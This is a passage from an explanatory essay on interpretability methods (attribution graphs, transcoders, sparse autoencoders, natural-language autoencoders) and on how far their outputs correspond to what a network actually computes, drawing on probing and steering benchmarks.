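Their graph for "36+59=" in Haiku has two main kinds of path. In one, latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a latent for that pair of digits, which feeds latents for sums ending in 5. Paths of the other kind compute the sum's approximate size. Together, a last digit of 5 and a total near 92 give the answer, 95.

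Some graphs leave out the most interesting step. In a story that has already mentioned "Aunt Sally", the model completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". That step happens in the attention pattern, which the method takes as given. The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War likewise leaves out how the model picked the right year.

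Error nodes can also hide the computation. When Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the source of the refusal. This is a serious limitation for safety research, since unusual prompts are often the ones researchers most want to understand.

### Checking a graph in the original model

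A graph describes the local replacement model exactly, but the original may work differently. To check a path, Ameisen and colleagues change its latents in the original model and see whether the later latents and the output respond as the graph predicts. They usually replace each latent's value with its negative.

Suppressing the latents for the final 6 in "36+59=" made Haiku answer 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became that of 9+9. The latents for the size of the sum were mostly unaffected, which is good evidence that the two kinds of path are separate in Haiku itself. The exact answer is harder to interpret, because suppressing the 9 gave 91, whereas 6+6 would have given a last digit of 2.

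The checks are easier to pass than they may appear. Ameisen and colleagues usually change several latents at once and choose the range of layers with the largest effect. They also keep the attention patterns fixed in the original model. Under these conditions, a latent's direct effect on the next one in a path is almost guaranteed, because it depends only on the same fixed weights that produced the arrow. The checks mainly test whether the effect reaches later latents and the output.

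Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader test on 20 prompts, without selecting particular paths. They removed each latent in turn and compared the effect on later latents with the influence calculated from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs predicted fairly well which effects would be large. The researchers also made identical changes to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the two models diverged much further over subsequent layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, even though they reconstructed activations better. A lower reconstruction error therefore does not show that a surrogate responds more faithfully to interventions.

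### The same output by a different computation

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls this kind of mismatch *mechanistic unfaithfulness* and shows how it can arise. He describes the work as preliminary, but the example is simple enough to follow by hand. A network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two units per number:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i),$$

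where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made the input $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$ appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned a latent that recognized $p$ as a whole and produced $p$ as its output, although the network does nothing special with that input.

Suppose, for example, that the new latent is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and no other latent is active near $p$. On $p$ its value is 1, and the transcoder correctly outputs 1 in each of the first three places. If we raise $x_1$ to 1.1, the network raises only its first output to 1.1, while the transcoder raises all three. So the transcoder misrepresents what each output depends on, even though its output on $p$ is correct.

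The sparsity penalty favours this mistake because one active latent replaces three. It favoured the "both" latent in the two-bit network for the same reason. In Olah's experiments, memorization depended on the penalty's strength multiplied by how often $p$ was repeated.

As a remedy, Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's *Jacobian* and the network's. The Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes for a small change in each input, so the penalty in effect makes a small intervention test part of the training. The memorizing latent disappeared, though some of the others remained slightly distorted. He doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a real model, because superposition probably adds many small sensitivities that are not worth reproducing.

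An ordinary transcoder can make only limited errors of this kind, because it has to reproduce the model's state after every layer. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably force them to be the same algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder is less constrained. Suppose a network computes $m$ from its input in one layer and then computes $y$ from $m$ in the next. Two latents could represent these two steps, or a single early latent could write both $m$ and $y$, leaving out the dependence of $y$ on $m$.

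Ameisen and colleagues' training objective makes the single latent cheaper. The penalty for a latent with value $a$ is proportional to $\tanh(c\,\lVert W \rVert\, a)$, where $c$ is a constant and $\lVert W \rVert$ is the length of all the latent's output directions joined into one vector. If every value and every separate output direction has size 1, the costs are

$$\text{two latents: } 2\tanh(c), \qquad \text{one latent: } \tanh(\sqrt{2}\,c).$$

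The single latent's penalty is at most 71% as large, and close to half as large when $c$ is large. The single latent can be used only if $y$ can be predicted from the early layer in one step, which may require a separate latent for each of many cases. But the penalty depends only on the latents active on a given input, so it can still be small when there are many special cases.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) found this failure in a small network that computes a logical function in known steps. The transcoder rewrote a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations. Its explanation matched the network's behaviour but did not show how the network produced it.

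It is less clear how often this happens in large models, where nobody knows the true steps. Ameisen and colleagues give a possible example with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Separate transcoders for each layer gave a path through seven latents for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder needed only latents in layer 1. Merging repeated steps makes a graph much easier to read. But the graph from the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph did not. If this reinforcement also occurs in the original model, the simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism.

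### What an explanation of the replacement model explains

For a single prompt, the local replacement model meets the *same outputs* grade by construction. The full replacement model meets it on about half of a deliberately difficult set of tokens. Both are closer to the original network than a decision tree would be, because they keep the network's attention layers and have to approximate each MLP's output as well as the final answer.

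When an intervention in the original model confirms a path, as with the last-digit path in Haiku, it supports *information used* for that path on that prompt. It does not establish *same parts and operations*, because the original might contain steps between the ones in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function closely near one point but may be far off elsewhere. An explanation based on the local model can therefore be right about why the original model gave a particular answer without being right about how it does addition in general.

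Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended the method, and Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, hosts their work. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* applies it to one small case. Replication guards against mistakes in a particular team's code or choice of prompts but, like retraining an SAE, less so against errors that the training objective rewards.

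### Open models in place of closed ones

Researchers outside the major AI companies often cannot do any of this with the models people use most, because they have no access to the activations. They study open models instead and hope the findings carry over. An open model used this way is a surrogate, but nobody trained it to imitate its target, so any correspondence has to come from similar data and training.

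*Surrogate Fidelity* measures how far this hope is justified, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The main test consists of 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question $x$, the researchers calculate a model's log-odds,

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}).$$

They then delete one sentence or word at a time and record how much $\ell$ changes, which shows how strongly the model's answer depended on the deleted text. The score for two models is $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. The table gives the median over pairs of models.

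| What the score compares | Deleting sentences | Deleting words |
|---|---|---|
| The two models' answers | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| The effect of each deletion on the answers | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Average attention to each piece of text | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Size of the internal change after a deletion | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| How far that change points towards yes or no | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| One model's attention and the effect of deletions on the other | 0.002 | 0.002 |

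The three rows on attention and internal changes cover only open models. They show why a general resemblance between two models can mislead. The models attend to much the same text, and deletions change their internals by similar amounts, but these similarities reveal little about which text determines the answer. Attention in one model barely predicts which text determines another model's answer.

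The gap between the first two rows arises partly because the scores pool questions whose correct answer is yes with those whose correct answer is no. Two models that usually answer correctly will have high log-odds on the first group and low log-odds on the second, which raises $r^2$ even if their log-odds are unrelated within each group. Among questions whose correct answer is yes, the scores were 0.50 for answers and 0.43 for the effects of deleting sentences. Among those whose correct answer is no, they were 0.41 and 0.43. Within each group, then, the models agree only moderately on both answers and reasons, so it would be an exaggeration to say that they agree on answers and disagree on reasons.

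An average also hides cases where the surrogate works well. The researchers used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o, a closed one. On the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing by word overlap. On the rest, it was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the questions where it predicted well.

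For closed models, the evidence moderately supports *same outputs*, including outputs after changes to the input. It cannot support the other grades, because nobody outside the company can examine or alter the target model's activations. Even the output test needs the probabilities of the possible answers, so the researchers had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which do not provide them to users.

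### Activations put into words

Natural language autoencoders, a method from 2026, represent an activation as ordinary text, where an SAE uses a list of coefficients. One part of the system describes the activation in words, and another tries to rebuild it from the description alone. The text is thus a readable surrogate for the activation.

If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried information about it, but the description may still be false when read as English. For the two-bit network, the first part could write "ship", "tree", "lamp" and "road" for the four possible states, and the second part could learn to decode these words perfectly, though a person reading "lamp" would learn nothing about $a$ or $b$. A less extreme system might write mostly sensible text but encode some of the information in the text's length or choice of synonyms.

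Good reconstruction also does not confirm that every statement in a description is true. If the description includes only that $a$ is 1, the second part can infer that $b$ is 1 and will usually be right. It can also learn to ignore false statements. To test a single statement, a researcher could delete or reverse it and see whether the rebuilt activation changes accordingly. Rewording the whole description while keeping its meaning would help detect a private code.

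Reconstruction is therefore evidence of *information present* if such tests show that the information is in the meaning of the words. For evidence of *information used*, the researcher would have to change a statement in the description, rebuild the activation from it, put that activation into the network, and check that the output changes as the new statement implies. She would also have to control for the reconstruction error, as with SAEs. Even a description that passed this test would cover only the state at one site, so it would not be evidence of *same parts and operations*.

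## Task comparisons: whether usefulness is evidence of correspondence

Researchers often compare interpretability methods by how well they perform a task, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. If a latent reliably detects lies, or makes a model talk about bridges whenever someone raises its value, people may conclude that it matches something in the network, because its success would otherwise seem to be a coincidence.

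### The argument from success

Philosophers have long debated the same inference about science. In 1975 Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Larry Laudan replied in 1981 with a list of successful theories about things that do not exist. One was the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. Laplace had used that theory to correct Newton's figure for the speed of sound.

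Van Fraassen, the constructive empiricist, had a simpler explanation for why current scientific theories succeed, which is that scientists drop the ones that fail. This explanation also fits dictionaries well. If someone searches 131,000 latents for the best detector of a concept, the one they select will probably detect it fairly well whether or not the network has a unit for that concept.

Realists answer that selection cannot explain a success that was unknown when the theory was chosen. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel proposed a wave theory of light. Siméon Poisson objected that it implied a bright spot at the centre of a round object's shadow, and François Arago then did the experiment and found the spot. But Fresnel also believed that light travels through an ether, which does not exist. The prediction depended on how waves add up, and later physicists kept that part of the theory. An unforeseen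 success is therefore evidence for the parts of a theory that the prediction depended on, but not for everything else in the theory.

### Four outcomes

Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four outcomes that people tend to run together when they call an SAE successful:

- *Recoverability*: the method recovers a known structure, where someone has specified one, as in artificial data.
- *Semantic interpretability*: a latent's description correctly predicts when the latent is active or what it does, and distinguishes it from other latents.
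- *Mechanistic faithfulness*: an explanation identifies computations that the original model uses.
- *Behavioural utility*: the construct does well at a stated task.

Task comparisons measure usefulness, which can change while the network stays the same. In one experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues review, researchers strengthened a circuit of sentiment-related latents in the language model Gemma 2 2B. This raised the model's score at classifying film reviews by 37.2 points with one wording of the prompt and by 3.0 points with another. The network and the latents were the same under both wordings, so the size of the gain does not measure how well the latents correspond to the network.

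Usefulness also depends on what people want. Information about a text's language helps someone who wants a model to reply in Welsh, but it hinders someone searching for documents on a topic in any language. One search method improves its results by removing this information.

### Detecting concepts that someone has specified

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) start from a version of the argument from success. They argue that if SAEs help us understand networks, SAEs should improve performance on some real task that is hard to fake. They chose probing and collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page.

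For each task, they found the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, and trained a probe on those. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations of Gemma 2 9B. Choosing the best of many SAE probes by its test score would have favoured SAEs unfairly. So for each task they chose the method that did best on validation data, and measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on the test data. With SAE probes included, they chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test result was slightly worse than without them.

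On average, SAE probes also did not help when training examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, they often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

An earlier test at Anthropic had slightly favoured SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the test's ordinary probes were too weak, because it combined information from all the tokens in a text in a way that suits latents better than raw activations. The share of tasks on which SAE probes won depended heavily on what they were compared with.

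| SAE probe reads | Ordinary probe reads | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value of each latent over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Whichever of the two does better in validation | Last token, or a learned weighting of all tokens | 8.7% |

There is a general reason to expect close results. The encoder computes the coefficients $z$ from the activation $h$, so they cannot carry more information about a property $Z$ than the activation does:

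$$I(Z; z) \le I(Z; h).$$

A dictionary can help only by making the information easier to extract, which should matter most when examples are scarce, so its failure with few examples is more informative than its failure with many. The failure with few examples is evidence against the dictionary having a few latents that match each of these 113 concepts. But people chose the concepts, and the network may have no unit for "ran on the front page". Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a list of the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

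The two-bit network, which stores $a$ and $b$ and outputs $a$, shows that a probing task can favor the wrong dictionary. Suppose the task is to detect whether exactly one bit is 1. No linear probe on latents for $a$ and $b$ can do this perfectly, but a linear probe on latents for "both", "only $a$" and "only $b$" can, by adding the last two. The second dictionary therefore scores higher, although the first one matches the variables that the network stores and the network never computes whether exactly one bit is 1.

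Some real successes have even less to do with the network's concepts. One latent separated human writing from ChatGPT text with an AUROC of 0.82 (chance is 0.5). It was active mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space.

### Steering towards concepts that someone has specified

In *AxBench* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared ways to make a model bring a chosen concept into its answers. A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it was fluent, whether it followed the user's instruction, and whether it included the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean,

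$$\frac{3}{1/s_1 + 1/s_2 + 1/s_3},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores nothing. Simply asking the model to include the concept worked better than raising a latent, as did fine-tuning.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, think this was unfair to SAEs because of how the latents were labelled. They relabelled latents with tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. For each tag, they looked for a latent that was active on a large share of the words in posts with that tag but seldom active in other posts. They then removed latents that scored poorly on a measure of influence over the output, kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs, and tuned the steering strength for each pair.

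On several forums, these latents scored about as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, did in *AxBench*. They still did worse than prompting, the simplest baseline, so the claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" is true of only some baselines.

The two papers also choose latents differently. *AxBench* starts with a concept and looks for a latent that matches it, while Jørgensen and Hansen start with the dictionary and keep the pairs that look most promising. Their results show that some latents steer well towards some concepts, but not that a user will find a latent for a particular concept. The new tags were also easier targets, since prompting improved with them too.

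Jørgensen and Hansen's result without the filter for influence over the output is more relevant to correspondence. Performance fell only modestly, and the tags, which then came entirely from the texts that activated a latent, still predicted what the model would write when someone raised that latent's activation. Selecting a latent because it is active on baseball posts does not by itself explain why it produces text about baseball. However, Jørgensen and Hansen go too far when they treat successful steering as confirmation of a latent's true label. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, and a damaged model may produce the concept by a route it does not normally use.

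Prompting does not always win. CLaS-Bench, a benchmark from 2026, tests whether researchers can make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen one of 32 languages. Its score combines how often the answer is in the right language with how relevant the answer is. Lamsiyah and colleagues report these results:

| Method | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 84.5 |
| Selecting language-specific neurons | 80.1 |
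| Prompt in English | 67.7 |
| Prompt in the target language | 67.3 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 48.6 |
| Difference between averages, using an SAE | 42.3 |
| Two other statistical methods | 23.6 and 15.1 |

The best method simply averages the activations on texts in the target language, subtracts the average on other texts, and adds the difference to the activations while the model runs. The SAE version scored half as much, but the comparison was not matched. The plain version used layer 20 and the SAE version used layer 25, and SAEs were available for only five layers. The benchmark's text and its table of settings also give different steering strengths for the SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the result favours the whole procedure with plain activations but does not show that the dictionary caused the lower score. The SAE version added back the reconstruction error, so degraded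 activations do not explain the gap.

The linear probe's score is a reason not to read too much into such gaps. The probe and the plain difference use the same kind of activations and no dictionary, but their scores are 36 points apart. A direction that is good for reading a property can be poor for changing it. Suppose one unit holds $s + n$, a signal plus some noise, and another holds the noise $n$ alone. The best probe for the signal subtracts the second unit from the first, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. But when the signal changes, the activation moves along $(1, 0)$. Steering along the probe's direction would also change the second unit, which has nothing to do with the signal. The probe's low score therefore does not show that the network fails to represent the signal, and the same goes for an SAE.

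### DeepMind's change of course

In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published negative results on SAEs and announced that it would give them lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, describe the change in priority as a response to the results on probing and steering. Lewis Smith, who was on the team, later wrote that "SAE realism" had lost influence. In a later statement of its "pragmatic vision", the team proposed to judge interpretability research by progress on concrete problems instead of aiming for a complete account of a network's workings.

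This is a sensible way to decide what to work on. A team that wants to detect harmful requests should use whichever detector works best, and an ordinary probe takes less compute to train than a dictionary. But the decision rests on comparing tools, and it would have been just as reasonable if every latent had matched a real feature and ordinary probes had read the same features equally well.

### Labels that do not fit

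A latent can also pass a demonstration when its description is wrong. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated Anthropic's well-known demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs and labels written by a language model, and the basic results held up. A latent in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When they increased its activation, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

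Another latent, in layer 29, was labelled "references to coffee" but was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about people at a funeral lowering something. The model used words such as "casket", whereas without the suppression it wrote about a coffin. A latent labelled "Morocco" was likewise active on "morsel" and "morals".

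Ronge and colleagues take such cases to undermine the claim that SAEs extract human concepts, but the cases are weaker evidence against the latents themselves. The "coff" latent behaves consistently, because its activity and the effect of suppressing it fit the same description, though not the one on its label. It could well be a real unit for a piece of a word. It would also detect coffee fairly well in text that seldom mentions coffins, so a task score could hide the error in its label.

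Other cases are harder to repair with a better label. In layer 18, five latents had labels about coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten terms to suit each label. The latent with the matching label was the most active on only two of the five lists. Three latents in different layers had identical labels but differed in both activity and effects. A latent labelled as about climate change was active on 97% of all tokens.

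Steering could also be erratic. With a tennis latent at strength 1, the model's answer for favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and became tennis only at strength 2. Raising a latent for "pigeons and airborne topics" produced the American robin as the model's example of a bird.

Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that these examples are hand-picked, so we can't infer from them how common such failures are. The examples still show that a few good demonstrations are not enough to validate a dictionary's labels.

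Ronge and colleagues conclude that predicting and controlling what a model does matters more for safety than interpreting its insides. They compare this with medicine, where regulators approve drugs based on trials without a full account of how the drugs work. The comparison supports careful testing, but trial results are a good guide only for patients like those who took part. Kästner and Crook argued for studying mechanisms because nobody can test a network on every kind of input it will meet.

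### Discovering concepts that nobody specified

Peng and colleagues think the negative results for SAEs are compatible with the continuing enthusiasm for them. In the tasks where SAEs did worse than other methods, someone had named the concept beforehand, and there are many good ways to detect or promote a named concept. SAEs have done better when the task was to discover the concept. An ordinary probe cannot produce a list of candidate concepts because it needs labels.

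One method, for example, uses an SAE to look for concepts that predict an outcome, such as which news headlines attract the most readers. The SAE is trained on numerical summaries of the headlines and produces candidate concepts, including "protests or actions of dissent" and "how to" questions, which researchers can then test as hypotheses. If a test succeeds, they have learned something about headlines and readers. This requires the latents to pick out real patterns in the text, but the network that produced the summaries doesn't have to use them.

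When researchers want to learn about the network itself, such as what a model represents while it adds two numbers, they can use a latent to form a hypothesis about the model's computation, but they have to test it by intervening. The latent can support the explanation without being part of it, as with LIME's picture of the snow behind the wolves.

Kantamneni and colleagues made two discoveries of this kind themselves. One was the difference in final punctuation between human and ChatGPT texts. The other was that some labels seemed to be wrong in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. They found this through a latent that seemed to be active on ungrammatical sentences. Its activity often didn't match the labels, and on inspection the labels often seemed to be wrong. In a sample of the labels, 25% were wrong according to a majority vote of three language models.

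They then found that they could have made both discoveries with ordinary logistic regression, and they present this as evidence against a special role for SAEs. But they had already found the problems with latents, so they knew what to look for when they tried logistic regression. That is at least weak evidence for Peng and colleagues' view. A fairer test would give two groups the same data and time, one with a dictionary and one without, and count both the discoveries that later tests confirmed and the false leads. Without a count of false leads, a list of striking discoveries leaves out the failures, as a list of successful theories does.

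Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly advise people with a known target to begin with a well-tuned probe, or with a plain direction if they want to steer the model. Training a dictionary is easier to justify when people can reuse it to explore many questions.

### When success is evidence

A success supports a claim of correspondence to the extent that it would have been unlikely without the correspondence. In the two-bit network, $a$ and $b$ agree on 90% of ordinary inputs. Suppose a detector predicts the output perfectly on ten inputs in a row, and we start out thinking it equally likely to read $a$ or $b$. A detector that reads $a$ always succeeds, while one that reads $b$ gets ten in a row with a probability of $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. The probability that our detector reads $a$ therefore rises only to

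$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.35} \approx 74\%.$$

Suppose that the ten inputs come from new data in which the bits are independent. A detector that reads $b$ then has only a $0.5^{10}$ chance, about one in a thousand, of getting all ten right, and the probability that ours reads $a$ rises to 99.9%. These ten successes are much better evidence than the first ten because the old correlation cannot explain them. Realists make the same point about Fresnel's bright spot.

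A failure on new data can refute a broad claim about a latent without refuting a narrower one. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" to detect the phrase "living room". Its AUROC was 0.99 in English but 0.64 after they translated the texts into French, and it did not activate on the French phrase. This refutes the claim that the latent represents living rooms regardless of language. The network may still have a real unit for the English phrase, which is the narrower claim that the English result supported.

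Success on every new input is still evidence only of *information present*. If the two-bit network had a third coordinate that always equalled $a$ but that no later step used, a detector on that coordinate would always predict the output correctly. Evidence of *information used* has to come from unforeseen success at predicting the effects of interventions.

Steering is an intervention, but most steering contests are a poor test of correspondence because researchers choose the latent, layer and strength that give the best score. In a better test, they would fix all three, along with a description of the latent's role, and then predict the results of changes nobody had tried. These should include changes within the latent's normal range and changes that should have no effect if the description is right. A method could pass this test and still score below prompting on *AxBench*.
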